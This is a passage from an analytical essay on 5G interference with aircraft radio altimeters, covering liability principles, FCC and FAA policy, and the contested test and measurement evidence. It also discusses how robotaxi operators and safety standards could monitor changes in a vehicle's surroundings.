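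Coase's argument therefore supports whichever fix costs least, whether it changes the transmitter or the receiver. That may be a third option. If tilting a few antennas solved the problem and cost the carrier $1 million in lost coverage, it would be the preferred fix in both versions.

Coase's result also requires bargaining to be cheap, as he stressed. When bargaining is expensive, the initial rule can determine what is done as well as who pays. According to the FCC, 43,562 aircraft are subject to the FAA's retrofit deadlines. A carrier cannot negotiate with all their owners, any of whom might hold out for more money, and the passengers are not party to the deal. A regulator therefore has to estimate which fix is cheapest and write it into a rule.

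### Harm claim thresholds and the 2023 policy

In 2013 the FCC's Technological Advisory Council, a panel of outside experts, proposed such a rule, called the harm claim threshold. The regulator would publish, for each frequency range, a level of interference that receivers must withstand. The owner of a receiver could complain only if measured signals exceeded this level at more than a stated share of places and times.

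Suppose the FCC had set a threshold in 2020 equivalent to −35 dBm per megahertz at the altimeter's input. The more interference-resistant altimeters in AVSI's tests would have passed, and the owners of the rest would have known they had to upgrade or bear the risk themselves. Carriers would have known how strong a signal they could deliver without facing a claim. Unlike a receiver standard, a threshold does not dictate the design, so an owner could fit a filter, move the antenna or improve the processing.

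The FCC opened an inquiry into receivers in April 2022. One response, which MITRE quotes, was that the FCC "should provide no protection for devices that listen out of band". Others answered that receivers could not bear all the responsibility for avoiding interference when powerful transmitters began using neighbouring frequencies. According to Communications Daily's *FCC May Consider Policy Statement as Next Step on Receiver Standards* (2022), most commenters opposed FCC-imposed receiver standards, while "safe harbors" that define harmful interference had wider support. The think tank ITIF (2022) wanted voluntary industry standards and a clear framework for judging disputes.

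A year later, the FCC issued guidance in a policy statement, *Principles for Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum and Opportunities for New Services*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the statement's nine principles include an expectation that users design receivers to reduce unwanted signals from nearby services. The law firm Venable's *In Response to Receiver NOI, FCC Issues Draft Spectrum Management Principles* (2023) described the draft as a way to manage coexistence without regulating receivers directly.

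This view has had little effect. In 2024 the experts and companies that GAO interviewed said that it is hard to design, buy or modify receivers for a radio environment that changes so fast. MITRE listed harm claim thresholds among the policy options in 2025, but it advised against universal receiver rules and favoured treating each band separately. It also found that the government's standard form for new federal radio systems does not cover how much interference the receiver can take at each frequency, which is the information needed to set a threshold.

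The FCC cited the policy statement in a footnote to its July 2026 order. The FAA set the binding requirement for altimeters, the interference tolerance mask. Like a harm claim threshold, the mask defines the interference that altimeters must withstand, but it gives aircraft owners no right to complain when a signal is stronger.

### Where the duty to tolerate runs out

Aviation has accepted a duty like this before. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the FAA received complaints that FM radio stations, which broadcast below 108 MHz, were disturbing landing and navigation receivers that operate just above that frequency. In 1985 ICAO added FM immunity requirements to its standards for landing receivers, and similar requirements followed for other equipment. The FAA also screens proposals for new FM stations. MITRE says the immunity standard only partly solved the problem.

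Altimeters are a harder case. MITRE lists conditions in which better receivers alone are least likely to be enough, and several apply here: the receiver must detect very faint signals, the neighbours are powerful, and the existing equipment is expensive to replace. Altimeters can also stay in service for decades. An airline that bought one in 1995 got a lawful instrument that met the standard of the day, and nobody could have told the airline what signal to prepare for. The FCC had asked about receiver performance as early as 2003, but such a general warning gave buyers no basis for choosing a filter.

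A duty to tolerate is therefore easiest to defend for equipment bought after the regulator published the limit. For older equipment, Coase's test may still favour a retrofit, since it compares only what each fix would cost from now on. The test does not determine whether the owner should pay for that retrofit. In 2026 the FCC decided that the auction winners would fund rebates.

The carriers' own principle counts against them when their unwanted emissions fall in the altimeters' band, between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. An altimeter can pick up these emissions while receiving only in its own band, so a better filter would not help. In 2020 the FCC judged its emission limits sufficient. Aerospace groups asked it in May of that year to reconsider, and in 2026 it granted their petition in part by tightening the limit on what base stations may emit into the altimeters' band.

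### Could a camera have a threshold?

Radio interference can be ranked by signal strength, so a single number can describe how much of it a receiver tolerates. A receiver that withstands a given signal will usually withstand a weaker one of the same kind, so one test also covers the weaker signals. Dlamini's coexistence margin relies on this ranking.

Images have no such scale. The number of pixels a change affects, and by how much, is a poor guide to its effect on driving. Repainting a warehouse changes a large part of the picture and probably makes no difference to how a vehicle should drive. A strip of leftover tape beside a lane line might shift the lane that the system detects, even though it changes very few pixels. A limit strict enough to rule out the tape would also rule out repainting the warehouse.

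Some outside changes have an obvious quantity to measure. Glare has a brightness, an LED sign flickers at some frequency, and a worn road marking has a measurable contrast with the asphalt. These cases resemble blocking because the camera receives too much light or too little useful signal. A city could publish a maximum brightness for roadside signs. Vehicle makers would have to design for signs up to that limit, and their customers could complain about brighter ones.

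For changes in the meaning of signs and other things on the street, a list might replace a numerical limit. Road authorities already publish manuals of permitted signs, markings and signals for human drivers. An authority could promise to stay within its manual, and makers could accept a duty to handle everything in it. This would give makers a stated limit, which would be fairer than telling them to expect the street to change. The manual would not cover shopfronts, though, and a network that recognises every sign in it may still fail when one stands in an unusual place at dusk.

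Combinations cause problems in radio too. MITRE describes how signals from two FM stations can mix inside an aircraft's receiver and produce interference in the aviation band, even though both stations broadcast below it. Engineers can calculate the frequencies at which this interference will appear and test for it, but they have no comparable way to work out which combinations of familiar things will cause a neural network to make an error.

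## The view that the operator of an automated system must watch for changes

If the combinations that will confuse a camera system can't be listed in advance, someone has to notice them on the street. Safety engineers and the regulators of vehicles and AI mostly give that job to whoever makes or runs the system. For a robotaxi fleet, one company often does both, while in aviation the altimeter maker, the aircraft maker and the airline share the job.

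### Why the duty would fall on the operator

A robotaxi depends on many people who have never heard of its operator. An electricity company powers the traffic signals, contractors repaint the lanes, and shopkeepers put up mirrors and screens. Requiring each of them to consult every robotaxi company before changing anything would be unworkable, and it would not cover changes caused by storms or cable thieves. The operator's own check works whatever the cause, so a vehicle that can detect a dark traffic signal can do so whether a storm, a failed transformer or a planned shutdown put it out.

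The operator and its suppliers also chose the sensors and the training data. The electricity company cannot tell whether a vehicle reads traffic signals with a camera or receives their state by radio. An operator can also close a neighbourhood to its vehicles within minutes, while a regulator may need days or weeks to issue an order.

The altimeter dispute is a problem for the claim about operators' knowledge. Airlines had no figure for how strong a signal on nearby frequencies their altimeters could tolerate, and the FAA got the manufacturers' data only three years after the 5G rollout in the Lower C-band. A duty to watch for changes is of little use unless someone must first document what the system relies on.

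### What standards and laws require

| Text | Who watches | For what | How soon they report | Changes made by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products | The company behind the product | Whether the assumptions in its safety argument still hold | No deadline to an authority | Covers trouble with roads and data networks |
| ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles | The vehicle's maker | Hazards that appear although nothing has broken | No deadline to an authority | Broad enough to include them |
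| EU AI Act, Articles 15, 72 and 73 | The provider, meaning the system's maker, partly with data from users | Whether a high-risk system still meets the Act's requirements | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Faults in the system's surroundings, and interaction with other AI systems |
| EU approval rules for driverless vehicles | The manufacturer | Crashes and other events relevant to safety | "Without delay" for serious crashes, one month for other events that need a remedy, and a yearly report | Problems with infrastructure outside the vehicle |
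| UN rules on automated driving | The manufacturer | "Critical" and "significant" occurrences | Prompt notice of critical ones, then short-term and periodic reports | Indirectly, because vehicles must obey local traffic rules |
| US aviation rules | Manufacturers and airlines | Failures, malfunctions and defects | 24 hours for manufacturers, 96 for airlines | Not mentioned |
| EU aviation rules | Crews, airlines, manufacturers and others | Occurrences that endanger an aircraft | 72 hours | Interference from lasers, fireworks and drones, among others |

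UL 4600 does the most to make companies write their assumptions down. UL Standards & Engagement (2023) published the current edition, the third, in March of that year. A company must produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe for a particular use in specified surroundings. After release, the company tracks safety performance indicators, partly to learn whether the assumptions in that argument are true. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives two examples: how often a single sensor fails to detect pedestrians, and how many collisions occur. The first is more useful for catching an outside change, because it can get worse before anyone is hurt.

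The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as dealing with performance limits and foreseeable misuse, so the standard applies even when every part works as designed. The survey cites the preliminary version, but the current edition dates from 2022. Under the standard, a maker sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It tries to reduce the number of unknown, hazardous scenarios before release, then keeps looking for more while the vehicle is in use. A road authority can create a new one by repainting a junction.

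Both standards are voluntary. The EU AI Act turns similar expectations into law, but most of them do not apply yet, and they will not apply directly to vehicles. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in "the environment in which the system operates". Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

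An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), postponed much of this. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The delay was partly to let companies have the technical standards first. It covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 15 is in that chapter, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. In practice, Article 72 has little to apply to, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

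*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also describes many components of automated driving as high-risk under the Act. But Article 2 leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own laws, and the European Commission only has to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The European Union's 2022 approval rules for driverless vehicles require the manufacturer to state the operating conditions, such as road type, top speed and the absence of snow. The manufacturer must also list the parameters that the system monitors and analyse what happens if supporting infrastructure outside the vehicle fails. In March 2026, the European Union (2026) amended the rules to specify that automated valet parking may use localisation markers and sensors outside the vehicle. A garage owner could then become an outside actor by moving a marker that the system relies on.

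The UN rules are newer. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One part, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). A parallel text is for the parties to a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. Each party decides through its own national process how much of the text to take into law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

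Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the UN drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. Regulators therefore decide less before release and depend more on what manufacturers notice afterwards. But Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) called safety assessment of vehicles in use "conceptual, not yet operational". The UN working group has already listed monitoring and reporting among the provisions to amend or improve, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

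Aviation has longer experience with reporting and tighter deadlines. In the United States, a "failure, malfunction, or defect" triggers the duty to report. An altimeter that shows a false height near a lawful base station has arguably malfunctioned, but a mechanic who tests it later will find no defect, and the enquiry may end there. In the EU, crews must report interference from lasers or fireworks even when the aircraft itself works perfectly.

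Most urgent reporting duties for road vehicles and AI systems are triggered by harm. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance that the AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to certain kinds of harm. An operator that notices a repainted junction confusing its vehicles and reroutes them before they cause harm would have nothing to report under that definition. The EU's vehicle rules are broader because they also recognise a "non-critical occurrence", which can be any circumstance that may have influenced the system's safety, but they call for rapid reporting only when the event needs a remedy.

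Carmakers want even narrower reporting triggers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the United States, objects that the draft UN threshold of "medical attention" could cover somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. The complaint is fair for crash reports, but limiting reports to serious crashes would also remove the minor events that might reveal a change in the surroundings early.

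The reports also go to authorities that supervise the vehicle or the AI system. Those authorities can demand a software fix, but they usually have no power over the electricity company or the mobile carrier.

### Turning "traffic signals are lit" into a monitored condition

A safety case for a robotaxi may include the assumption that traffic signals are lit. To monitor that assumption, an engineer needs a measurement, a threshold and a response, and must choose specific numbers.

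The measurement uses the vehicle's map, which lists the signals ahead. At each junction the camera checks whether any lamp facing the vehicle is lit. LED lamps flicker and a lorry may block the view, so the threshold is two seconds of clear view without a lit lamp on any of the signals.

The vehicle must still be able to stop after those two seconds. If it travels at speed $v$, watches for time $t$ and brakes at rate $a$, it needs a distance of

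$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, the vehicle travels 28 metres while the camera watches the signals and another 32 metres while braking gently at 3 metres per second squared. The camera therefore needs a clear view from 60 metres before the stop line. If a bend hides the signals until 40 metres before the stop line, the vehicle must approach at no more than about 38 km/h. So the assumption about lamps limits the vehicle's speed, which the engineer might not have expected from that one line of the safety case.

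When the vehicle detects a dark signal, it stops and treats the junction as an all-way stop, as California law requires of human drivers. The company needs a separate threshold for closing a district to the fleet. If one check in 1,000 wrongly finds a dark signal, and 500 vehicles each pass 200 signals a day, the fleet will produce about 100 false alarms daily, far too many for the company to close a district each time.

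The company could instead wait until vehicles report three neighbouring junctions dark within ten minutes. If the errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in three checks would be one in a billion. But low sun can dazzle cameras along a whole street, so at least one report should come from a vehicle facing another way. Once the threshold was met, the company would stop sending vehicles into the district, route those already there around the dark junctions and tell the city. It would resume service after the signals had stayed lit for, say, half an hour.

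The response must also work during a large blackout. Suppose each vehicle needs a remote worker's confirmation before it crosses a junction where the signals are out. If 100 vehicles in the district each reach such a junction every two minutes, the workers receive 50 requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, 25 people must be answering at once, but a company that planned for single broken signals might have three on duty.

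Even then, the monitor detects only one way the assumption can fail. A signal may be lit but turned the wrong way, or a contractor may have covered it with a bag and put a temporary one beside it.

### Changes the operator cannot see coming

A monitor reacts only when the lights go out, even if the electricity company scheduled the shutdown two weeks earlier. Supporters of the view reply that watching includes reading notices of roadworks, power cuts and new radio licences. This is sensible where such notices exist, but outside actors have to publish them, so part of the duty moves back to those actors.

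The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that in the United States the authority to define road conditions varies from place to place. It also considers it impractical to maintain a different software version for every jurisdiction's traffic rules, given how often the rules change. The Alliance, as an industry group, has an interest in saying so, but a company operating in hundreds of towns could not read all their notices by hand, and software could do it only if the towns published usable data.

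Assumptions that nobody wrote down are harder to monitor. An engineer working from the old altimeter standards would have had no reason to watch for powerful transmitters in the neighbouring band. Underwriters Laboratories describes the requirements of UL 4600 as necessary "but possibly not sufficient", and treats the standard's lists of topics as deliberately incomplete.

The best reply is to monitor the system's behaviour as well as its stated assumptions. If vehicles start braking hard at a junction they used to cross smoothly, something has changed, even if no one can say what. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) asks for monitoring that gives an early indication when a vehicle responds differently from the approved system. This can catch an unlisted change, but it will miss an error that leaves the vehicle driving as smoothly as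 before.

Finding the cause may then take weeks. Meanwhile, the company can narrow the conditions in which it operates. The Alliance asks that small adjustments to these conditions not require full recertification. Its interest here is largely the same as the public's, because companies would be slower to admit that their stated conditions were out of date if every correction required a new approval.

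### Withdrawing instead of giving orders

Supporters of this view consider it enough that an operator can stop relying on a sensor, even though it cannot order a carrier to switch off a mast or a city to restore a road marking. For vehicles, this fallback is called a minimal risk condition and is usually a safe stop. Under China's mandatory standard for automated driving, if a human who should take over fails to do so, the vehicle must aim to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. The FAA used the same idea when it prohibited some low-visibility landings near 5G base stations.

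Stopping can itself cause trouble. The EU's approval tests check that a vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic by stopping in its lane too often. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so it has to climb away and may need to divert to an airport with better weather. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* covers a rule that lets emergency officials name an area that autonomous vehicles must leave or avoid. Officials on the ground who see a problem first can then start the withdrawal without waiting for the operator's monitors.

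An operator also loses revenue each time it withdraws a system from use, which gives it a reason to set loose thresholds for withdrawal. Whoever changed the surroundings loses nothing, and so has no reason to choose a less disruptive method or date. A mobile carrier could close an airport to low-visibility landings by switching on a mast, even if the airlines had fully met their duty to watch for changes.

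Outside scrutiny would help with the loose thresholds. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants independent checks of safety cases, which could otherwise become a "documentation exercise". It also wants incident reports to state the miles driven, whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain, and whether it withdrew to a minimal risk condition. Regulators could then track how often vehicles withdraw and investigate places where withdrawals cluster. Reporting on the design domain would be less useful for a change nobody foresaw. If the domain's stated conditions never mentioned nearby transmitters or new road paint, the company could truthfully report that its vehicle was inside the domain when it went wrong.

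## How much 5G interference reaches aircraft altimeters

Whether anyone needed to act depends on how strong a 5G signal an altimeter can withstand and how strong a signal it receives in flight. Engineers measure the altimeter's tolerance in the laboratory and the signal strength by flying past base stations. Reports from airline service should show whether the signal ever exceeds that tolerance, but they are harder to interpret than either kind of test.

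AVSI's failure thresholds range from −51 to −21 dBm per megahertz, so the distance at which a base station could make an altimeter fail varies widely. By a rough calculation for open space, a base station transmitting at the highest US power limit produces −51 dBm per megahertz about four kilometres away in its main beam, and −21 dBm about 120 metres away. If the signal going up towards the aircraft is 20 dB weaker than the main beam, an illustrative figure, those distances shrink to about 400 and 12 metres. At that weaker level, one altimeter might fail on an ordinary approach past a mast, while another would keep working unless the aircraft came within about 12 metres of it. The calculation ignores the altimeter's own antenna, whose effect depends on the aircraft's position.

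### Seven altimeters on a bench

AVSI's *Behavior of Radio Altimeters Subject to Out-Of-Band Interference* (2019) covers seven altimeter types used across airliners, business jets, light aircraft and helicopters. At Texas A&M University, engineers connected each altimeter's transmitter to its own receiver through a spool of optical fibre. The fibre delayed the signal by the time an echo would take to return from 200, 1,000 or 2,000 feet. Attenuators then weakened the signal to match an echo from poorly reflecting ground.

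The 200-foot test simulated a landing aircraft crossing the start of a runway while other aircraft waited nearby. Fourteen oscillators imitated the altimeters of five aircraft on the ground. Two more imitated the landing aircraft's other altimeters when the altimeter being tested was a model that airlines normally install in pairs or threes.

The team then added interference that started at 3.7 GHz and was 50 to 480 MHz wide. They used a generic signal with evenly spread power because nobody had yet settled what form the new transmissions would take. They switched it on for ten seconds and off for seven, raising the power by one decibel each time.

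An altimeter failed at a given power if any one of three things happened:

- its average height moved by more than 0.5% from the undisturbed value;
- more than 2% of its readings fell outside a band of 2% either side of that value;
- it marked even one reading as unavailable.

The last of these is a failure that the aircraft's other systems can recognise. A bench failure therefore doesn't always mean a silent error.

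Six of the seven altimeter types performed similarly. They tolerated a roughly constant level of interference until it filled the band up to about 3.9 GHz. As it spread further towards 4.2 GHz, they tolerated up to 30 dB less. The seventh type did much worse, especially at 200 feet. It sometimes failed at the lowest power tested, so its real limit may be below that. It was a much cheaper model, but the FAA had approved it, and many light aircraft and small helicopters carried it.

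AVSI called these results "very preliminary" and said it had released them early so the FCC could consider them. The tests did not account for how close aircraft come to base stations, and T-Mobile's consultants criticized that omission.

### From bench results to a warning about aircraft

RTCA, the US avionics standards body, tried to fill that gap with an assessment published in October 2020. The assessment combined AVSI's measurements, which by then covered nine altimeters, with a model of the signals that aircraft would meet near a base station. Aviation Community's *Proposed Mitigations for Flexible Use Licenses to Protect Existing Aeronautical Radar Altimeters* (2020), a filing by 13 aviation organisations and companies, describes the assessment's three groups of aircraft and estimates how many aircraft are in each. 5G Americas, a wireless industry group, reports the main results and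 disputes them.

| Aircraft group | US aircraft with altimeters | Excess from the main 5G signal | Excess from base stations' unwanted emissions | Excess from phones on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 5,274 | 14 dB | None | None |
| Regional, business and light aeroplanes | 23,961 to 52,808 | More than 40 dB | 27.5 dB | 34 to 47 dB |
| Helicopters | 4,987 to 5,379 | More than 40 dB | 11 dB | 34 to 47 dB |

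"Excess" here means how far the modelled interference exceeded the level RTCA considered safe. An excess of 14 dB is about 25 times the safe power, and 40 dB is ten thousand times. The figures for phones assume five phones transmitting at once at full power. Phones on the ground caused no excess.

According to Flight Safety Foundation's *RTCA Sees ‘Widespread’ Risks to Aviation*, RTCA concluded that 5G in this band presented a "major risk", with possible consequences including crashes with multiple deaths. By February 2022 its wording was milder. RTCA's *Potential 5G Interference to Radar Altimeters Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) states that interference "was possible" given what the telecoms industry had said about its signals. The milder wording fits the method better, because RTCA used the worst measurement in each group and assumed an unfavourable situation, which can show that interference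 is possible but not how often it would happen.

### The wireless industry's objections

Much of the criticism concerned which altimeters AVSI had tested. AVSI did not name the models, so outsiders could not check how common or how old they were. CTIA, the wireless trade association, said some had been certified 40 years earlier and might no longer be in use, according to SKYbrary's *Radio Altimeter Interference* (2022). The mobile industry was still complaining five years after the assessment. GSMA's *5G and Aviation Altimeters* (2025) notes that RTCA published no detailed information on where individual models were in use, and that its research partner released only some anonymised information, in late 2021.

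According to 5G Americas, a single poorly performing altimeter model determined the results for both smaller aeroplanes and helicopters. If so, little can be inferred about a typical light aircraft from the excess of more than 40 dB. But it is reasonable to use the worst model to judge whether every approved altimeter will be safe, and AVSI's outlier was approved and common.

A second group of objections concerned the test settings. AVSI had earlier tested altimeters against short-range radio links, which the aviation industry itself wanted as a replacement for some of the wiring inside aircraft. 5G Americas compared the two sets of tests and found the 5G version 16 dB stricter. In the 5G tests, AVSI had added 6 dB for losses in the aircraft's cables, 4 dB for measurement error and 6 dB as a safety margin. Without these additions, interference for airliners would go from 14 dB over the limit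 to 2 dB under it, assuming that each decibel counts in full.

The complaint about consistency is fair, but it does not show which set of tests was right. Real altimeters have cables, and AVSI took 3 dB for each of the two cables as typical of many airliners. Keeping that allowance and removing the other two allowances leaves an excess of 4 dB. The wireless industry's comparison may therefore be a better argument for retesting the aviation industry's radio links than for relaxing the 5G tests.

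5G Americas also objected that airliners cross the start of a runway at no more than 60 feet, not at 200. An aircraft at 50 feet receives an echo 36 dB stronger, partly because it is lower and partly because a paved runway reflects better than rough ground. The other altimeters on the ground would also cause 24 dB less interference.

An aircraft does pass through 200 feet, but about half a mile earlier, where the altimeters at the airport hardly matter. By 5G Americas' own figures, though, its echo over rough ground at that point can be as weak as the one AVSI simulated. AVSI's tests at 1,000 and 2,000 feet included no aircraft on the ground, and tolerance still fell as the interference spread upwards in frequency, so the crowded airport, though unrealistic, cannot explain the whole result.

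AVSI's tests also defined failure more strictly than the certification standard does. At 200 feet, the tests counted an average shift of one foot as a failure, whereas the standard for automatic landing allows an error of six feet. AVSI chose stricter criteria because strong interference shifted the average height as well as scattering individual readings. This is defensible because an altimeter needs some of its six feet for other errors, such as those from uneven ground. The effect on the results depends on how fast errors grow with interference power. If an increase of two or three decibels takes an altimeter from a one-foot error to no usable height, a looser definition would hardly change the threshold.

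The last major objection was to RTCA's model of the base station. RTCA had assumed an urban antenna that steered its signal 30 degrees downwards electronically, which produced a strong stray beam above the mast. CTIA replied that a real antenna would also be tilted 10 degrees by hand, which would remove the stray beam. RTCA modelled this in an appendix, and the signal fell by 14 dB.

For airliners, the conclusion depended on contested choices, any of which could account for much or all of the excess. But for smaller aircraft, subtracting all 16 dB for the test settings and another 14 dB for the stray beam would still leave an excess of more than 10 dB for the worst model.

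The two industries also disagreed about who had taken part in RTCA's group. CTIA told the FCC that the group had no representation from the wireless industry. According to the Aviation Community, wireless representatives attended at first, withdrew for their own reasons and then sent criticisms of the draft. AVSI later responded to the complaint about documentation with a three-volume report, which it says lists tolerance thresholds from its own tests and from tests by altimeter manufacturers. AVSI's *AFE 76s2 Report* maintains that RTCA's assessment established a "credible risk" under the FCC's original rules.

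### Flying around real base stations

A joint US programme set out to replace some of these assumptions with measurements. The Department of Defense led it, and its members included the FAA, the FCC, the three largest US mobile carriers, Boeing, several airlines and AVSI. Most of the altimeters it tested were military models, but some also fly on civilian aircraft. The programme had four parts:

- MITRE fed 5G signals into altimeters on a bench and raised the power until they stopped working properly.
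- Pilots flew aircraft with a range of altimeters near 5G transmitters in Utah and Texas, so that engineers could compare the readings with the transmitters on and off.
- Engineers measured the signals from altimeters on taxiing aircraft at one military and one civilian airfield. This was a check on the kind of crowded-airport interference that AVSI had simulated.
- A laboratory of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the US government's own spectrum, measured what 5G base stations transmit in each direction and at each frequency.

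Johnson (2022) reported in April, in *Hill AFB supports DoD 5G quick reaction tests*, that the Utah flights used both helicopters and aeroplanes in critical phases of flight. At a conference in June, Frank Sanders of the NTIA laboratory said that preliminary tests were not showing interference from 5G signals. Communications Daily's *Preliminary Testing of C-Band 5G/Altimeter Not Showing Harmful Interference* (2022) reported that the programme had by then tested radios from only two of the three manufacturers. Sanders added that filters on the altimeters, the transmitters or both could probably fix any interference that later tests found.

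This early result is encouraging, and it is consistent with AVSI's bench tests. On a bench, engineers raise the interference until the altimeter fails, whereas an aircraft in flight receives only the interference that a particular transmitter delivers along a particular path. An altimeter can therefore work on every test flight and still fail on the bench when the interference is a few decibels stronger.

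The programme's most detailed public results concern the transmitters. Sanders, Calahan and colleagues flew helicopters with calibrated antennas around base stations at a radio quiet zone near Boulder, Colorado, and also measured the transmitters' spectra from the ground (*Measurements of 5G New Radio Spectral and Spatial Power Emissions*, 2022). They tested Lower C-band radios from all three manufacturers then supplying the US market.

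All three radio models had effective filters that cut off at 4 GHz. Inside the altimeters' band, their emissions were below −37.5 dBm per megahertz for one model and below −48.5 for another. The measuring equipment could not detect anything weaker, so the true values may be lower. The radios' emissions were at least 24 dB below the FCC's limit at the time, which was −13 dBm per megahertz.

The measurements weaken part of RTCA's assessment, which assumed unwanted emissions of −20 dBm per megahertz. Using the measured bounds instead lowers the estimated interference by 17.5 to 28.5 dB, which eliminates the 11 dB excess for helicopters. For smaller aeroplanes, the 27.5 dB excess falls to 10 dB at the highest measured bound and disappears at the lowest.

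If unwanted emissions were this weak, any trouble was more likely to come from blocking by the strong main signal. Sanders and colleagues therefore suggested that better filters on the altimeters might solve the problem. This supports the carriers' account that the weakness was in the altimeters, but it also means the weakness was real if existing filters let through too much of the main signal.

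The helicopter flights showed that much less power goes upward than into the beams aimed at phones on the ground, and the signal was especially weak directly above the antennas. The reduction varied with direction, so engineers analysing a particular approach need the data rather than a single figure. In 2020, the aviation groups had worried that several base stations together might be worse than the single one RTCA had modelled. Near a pair of transmitters, the closer one dominated and the other's contribution quickly became insignificant, so the main concern is usually one nearby mast.

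NTIA's laboratory later concluded from its research that it "can be possible" for 5G base stations to coexist safely with altimeters (NTIA, 2023). The October 2022 report on transmitters measured what the base stations sent out. It did not include the bench thresholds or the flight results, which the programme planned to publish separately, so it does not show how close any altimeter came to failing.

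### Why clean radios today do not settle the matter

The manufacturers' filters were better than the law required. A later radio model could legally have leaked far more, so Sanders and colleagues suggested that the FCC might check future radios. The carriers had meanwhile promised the FAA that they would keep unwanted emissions below −48 dBm per megahertz, and in 2026 the FCC added a similar limit to its rules.

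A filter that cuts off at 4 GHz also won't work for the Upper C-band, where new transmitters may operate up to 4.16 GHz. Existing transmitters have more than 200 MHz to reduce their leakage before the altimeters' band begins, while the new ones will have as little as 40 MHz.

Redman, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Radar Altimeter Interference Contextualization*, a study for the FAA, work through an example of what could go wrong. A base station's power amplifier distorts a strong signal slightly, and the distortion mixes its frequencies. If the signal runs from 4,060 to 4,160 MHz, its two edges can combine to produce a new component at twice the higher frequency minus the lower one:

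$$2 \times 4160 - 4060 = 4260 \text{ MHz}$$

Distortion from the base station's amplifiers falls inside the altimeters' band. Starting from the maximum of 65 dBm per megahertz, Redman and colleagues subtract 18 dB because the distortion is weaker than the signal, and 46 dB for a typical commercial filter. That leaves 1 dBm per megahertz, well above even the old limit. Real base stations should emit less, because they correct their amplifiers digitally to prevent most of this distortion, but the calculation shows how much they rely on that correction. The same study found that the main signal should be safe for altimeters built to the FAA's new standard, but unwanted emissions at the old limit would not be.

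### What the European studies add

European spectrum authorities began studying the question in early 2021 but made little progress because they had no altimeter data from the aviation side. At a meeting that March, according to 5G Americas, European Commission officials said the EU's aviation safety agency knew of no interference from 5G base stations and no condition that compromised safety.

The resulting study, which the ECC approved in November 2024, used thresholds measured on several airliner altimeters. It covered public 5G networks between 3.4 and 3.8 GHz and local or private networks between 3.8 and 4.2 GHz. The second range overlaps the US Upper C-band, but the European networks there use low or medium power. The study is therefore useful for judging whether a factory's private network could disturb a passing airliner's altimeter. It is much less useful for assessing interference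 from a full-power American mast at the same frequency, or the effects on the light aircraft and helicopters that did worst in AVSI's tests.

European experience was also not independent of the American dispute. France introduced its precautions around airports in November 2020 on the basis of RTCA's assessment, according to the aviation groups' filing. Wireless carriers later cited the absence of trouble in France as evidence against RTCA, even though those precautions were already in place.

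5G Americas also cited the US Navy's very powerful radars, which have operated below 3.7 GHz for decades, apparently without disturbing altimeters. This is useful evidence about the lower end of the band. But a radar sends short pulses in a rotating beam, while a base station can transmit most of the time. AVSI also found that altimeters became more sensitive to interference only when it extended above about 3.9 GHz.

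### Reports from pilots and airlines

In one count, the FAA had roughly 420 reports of altimeter trouble near known 5G sites. It attributed about 315 to other causes and could not rule out 5G in about 100. In a November 2022 count, the agency had reviewed 568 reports and considered 5G a possible cause in 103. NASA's database of voluntary safety reports had 143 entries for 2022 that mentioned "5G". These totals can overlap, so adding them could count some incidents twice. The NASA figure is the weakest evidence of interference, because a pilot may mention 5G only to complain about a confusing notice.

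The hundred or so unexplained cases cannot all be counted as interference, because altimeters fail for many reasons. The faults are often intermittent, and a mechanic may find nothing wrong the next day. Even after a full investigation, the Dutch Safety Board could not explain the reading of −8 feet on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. If the same fault had occurred beside a 5G mast in 2022, the FAA would probably have had to list it among the cases where it could not rule out interference.

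An altimeter fault near a 5G mast is also weak evidence of interference, because carriers built their first networks around cities, where the large airports are. If 80% of approaches pass near a mast and 5G has no effect on altimeters, about 80% of ordinary altimeter faults will still occur near a mast. A better test would compare the rate of unexplained faults per thousand approaches near masts and away from them, for the same altimeter model, before and after the carriers turned on 5G. That comparison would need to allow for changes in reporting, since pilots who had just read a warning about 5G were more likely to report a flicker they would once have ignored.

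The counts can also be too low. A pilot cannot report a wrong height that nobody noticed, and small errors on a clear day may have no visible effect. So the reports don't establish a minimum or a maximum for how many times interference occurred.

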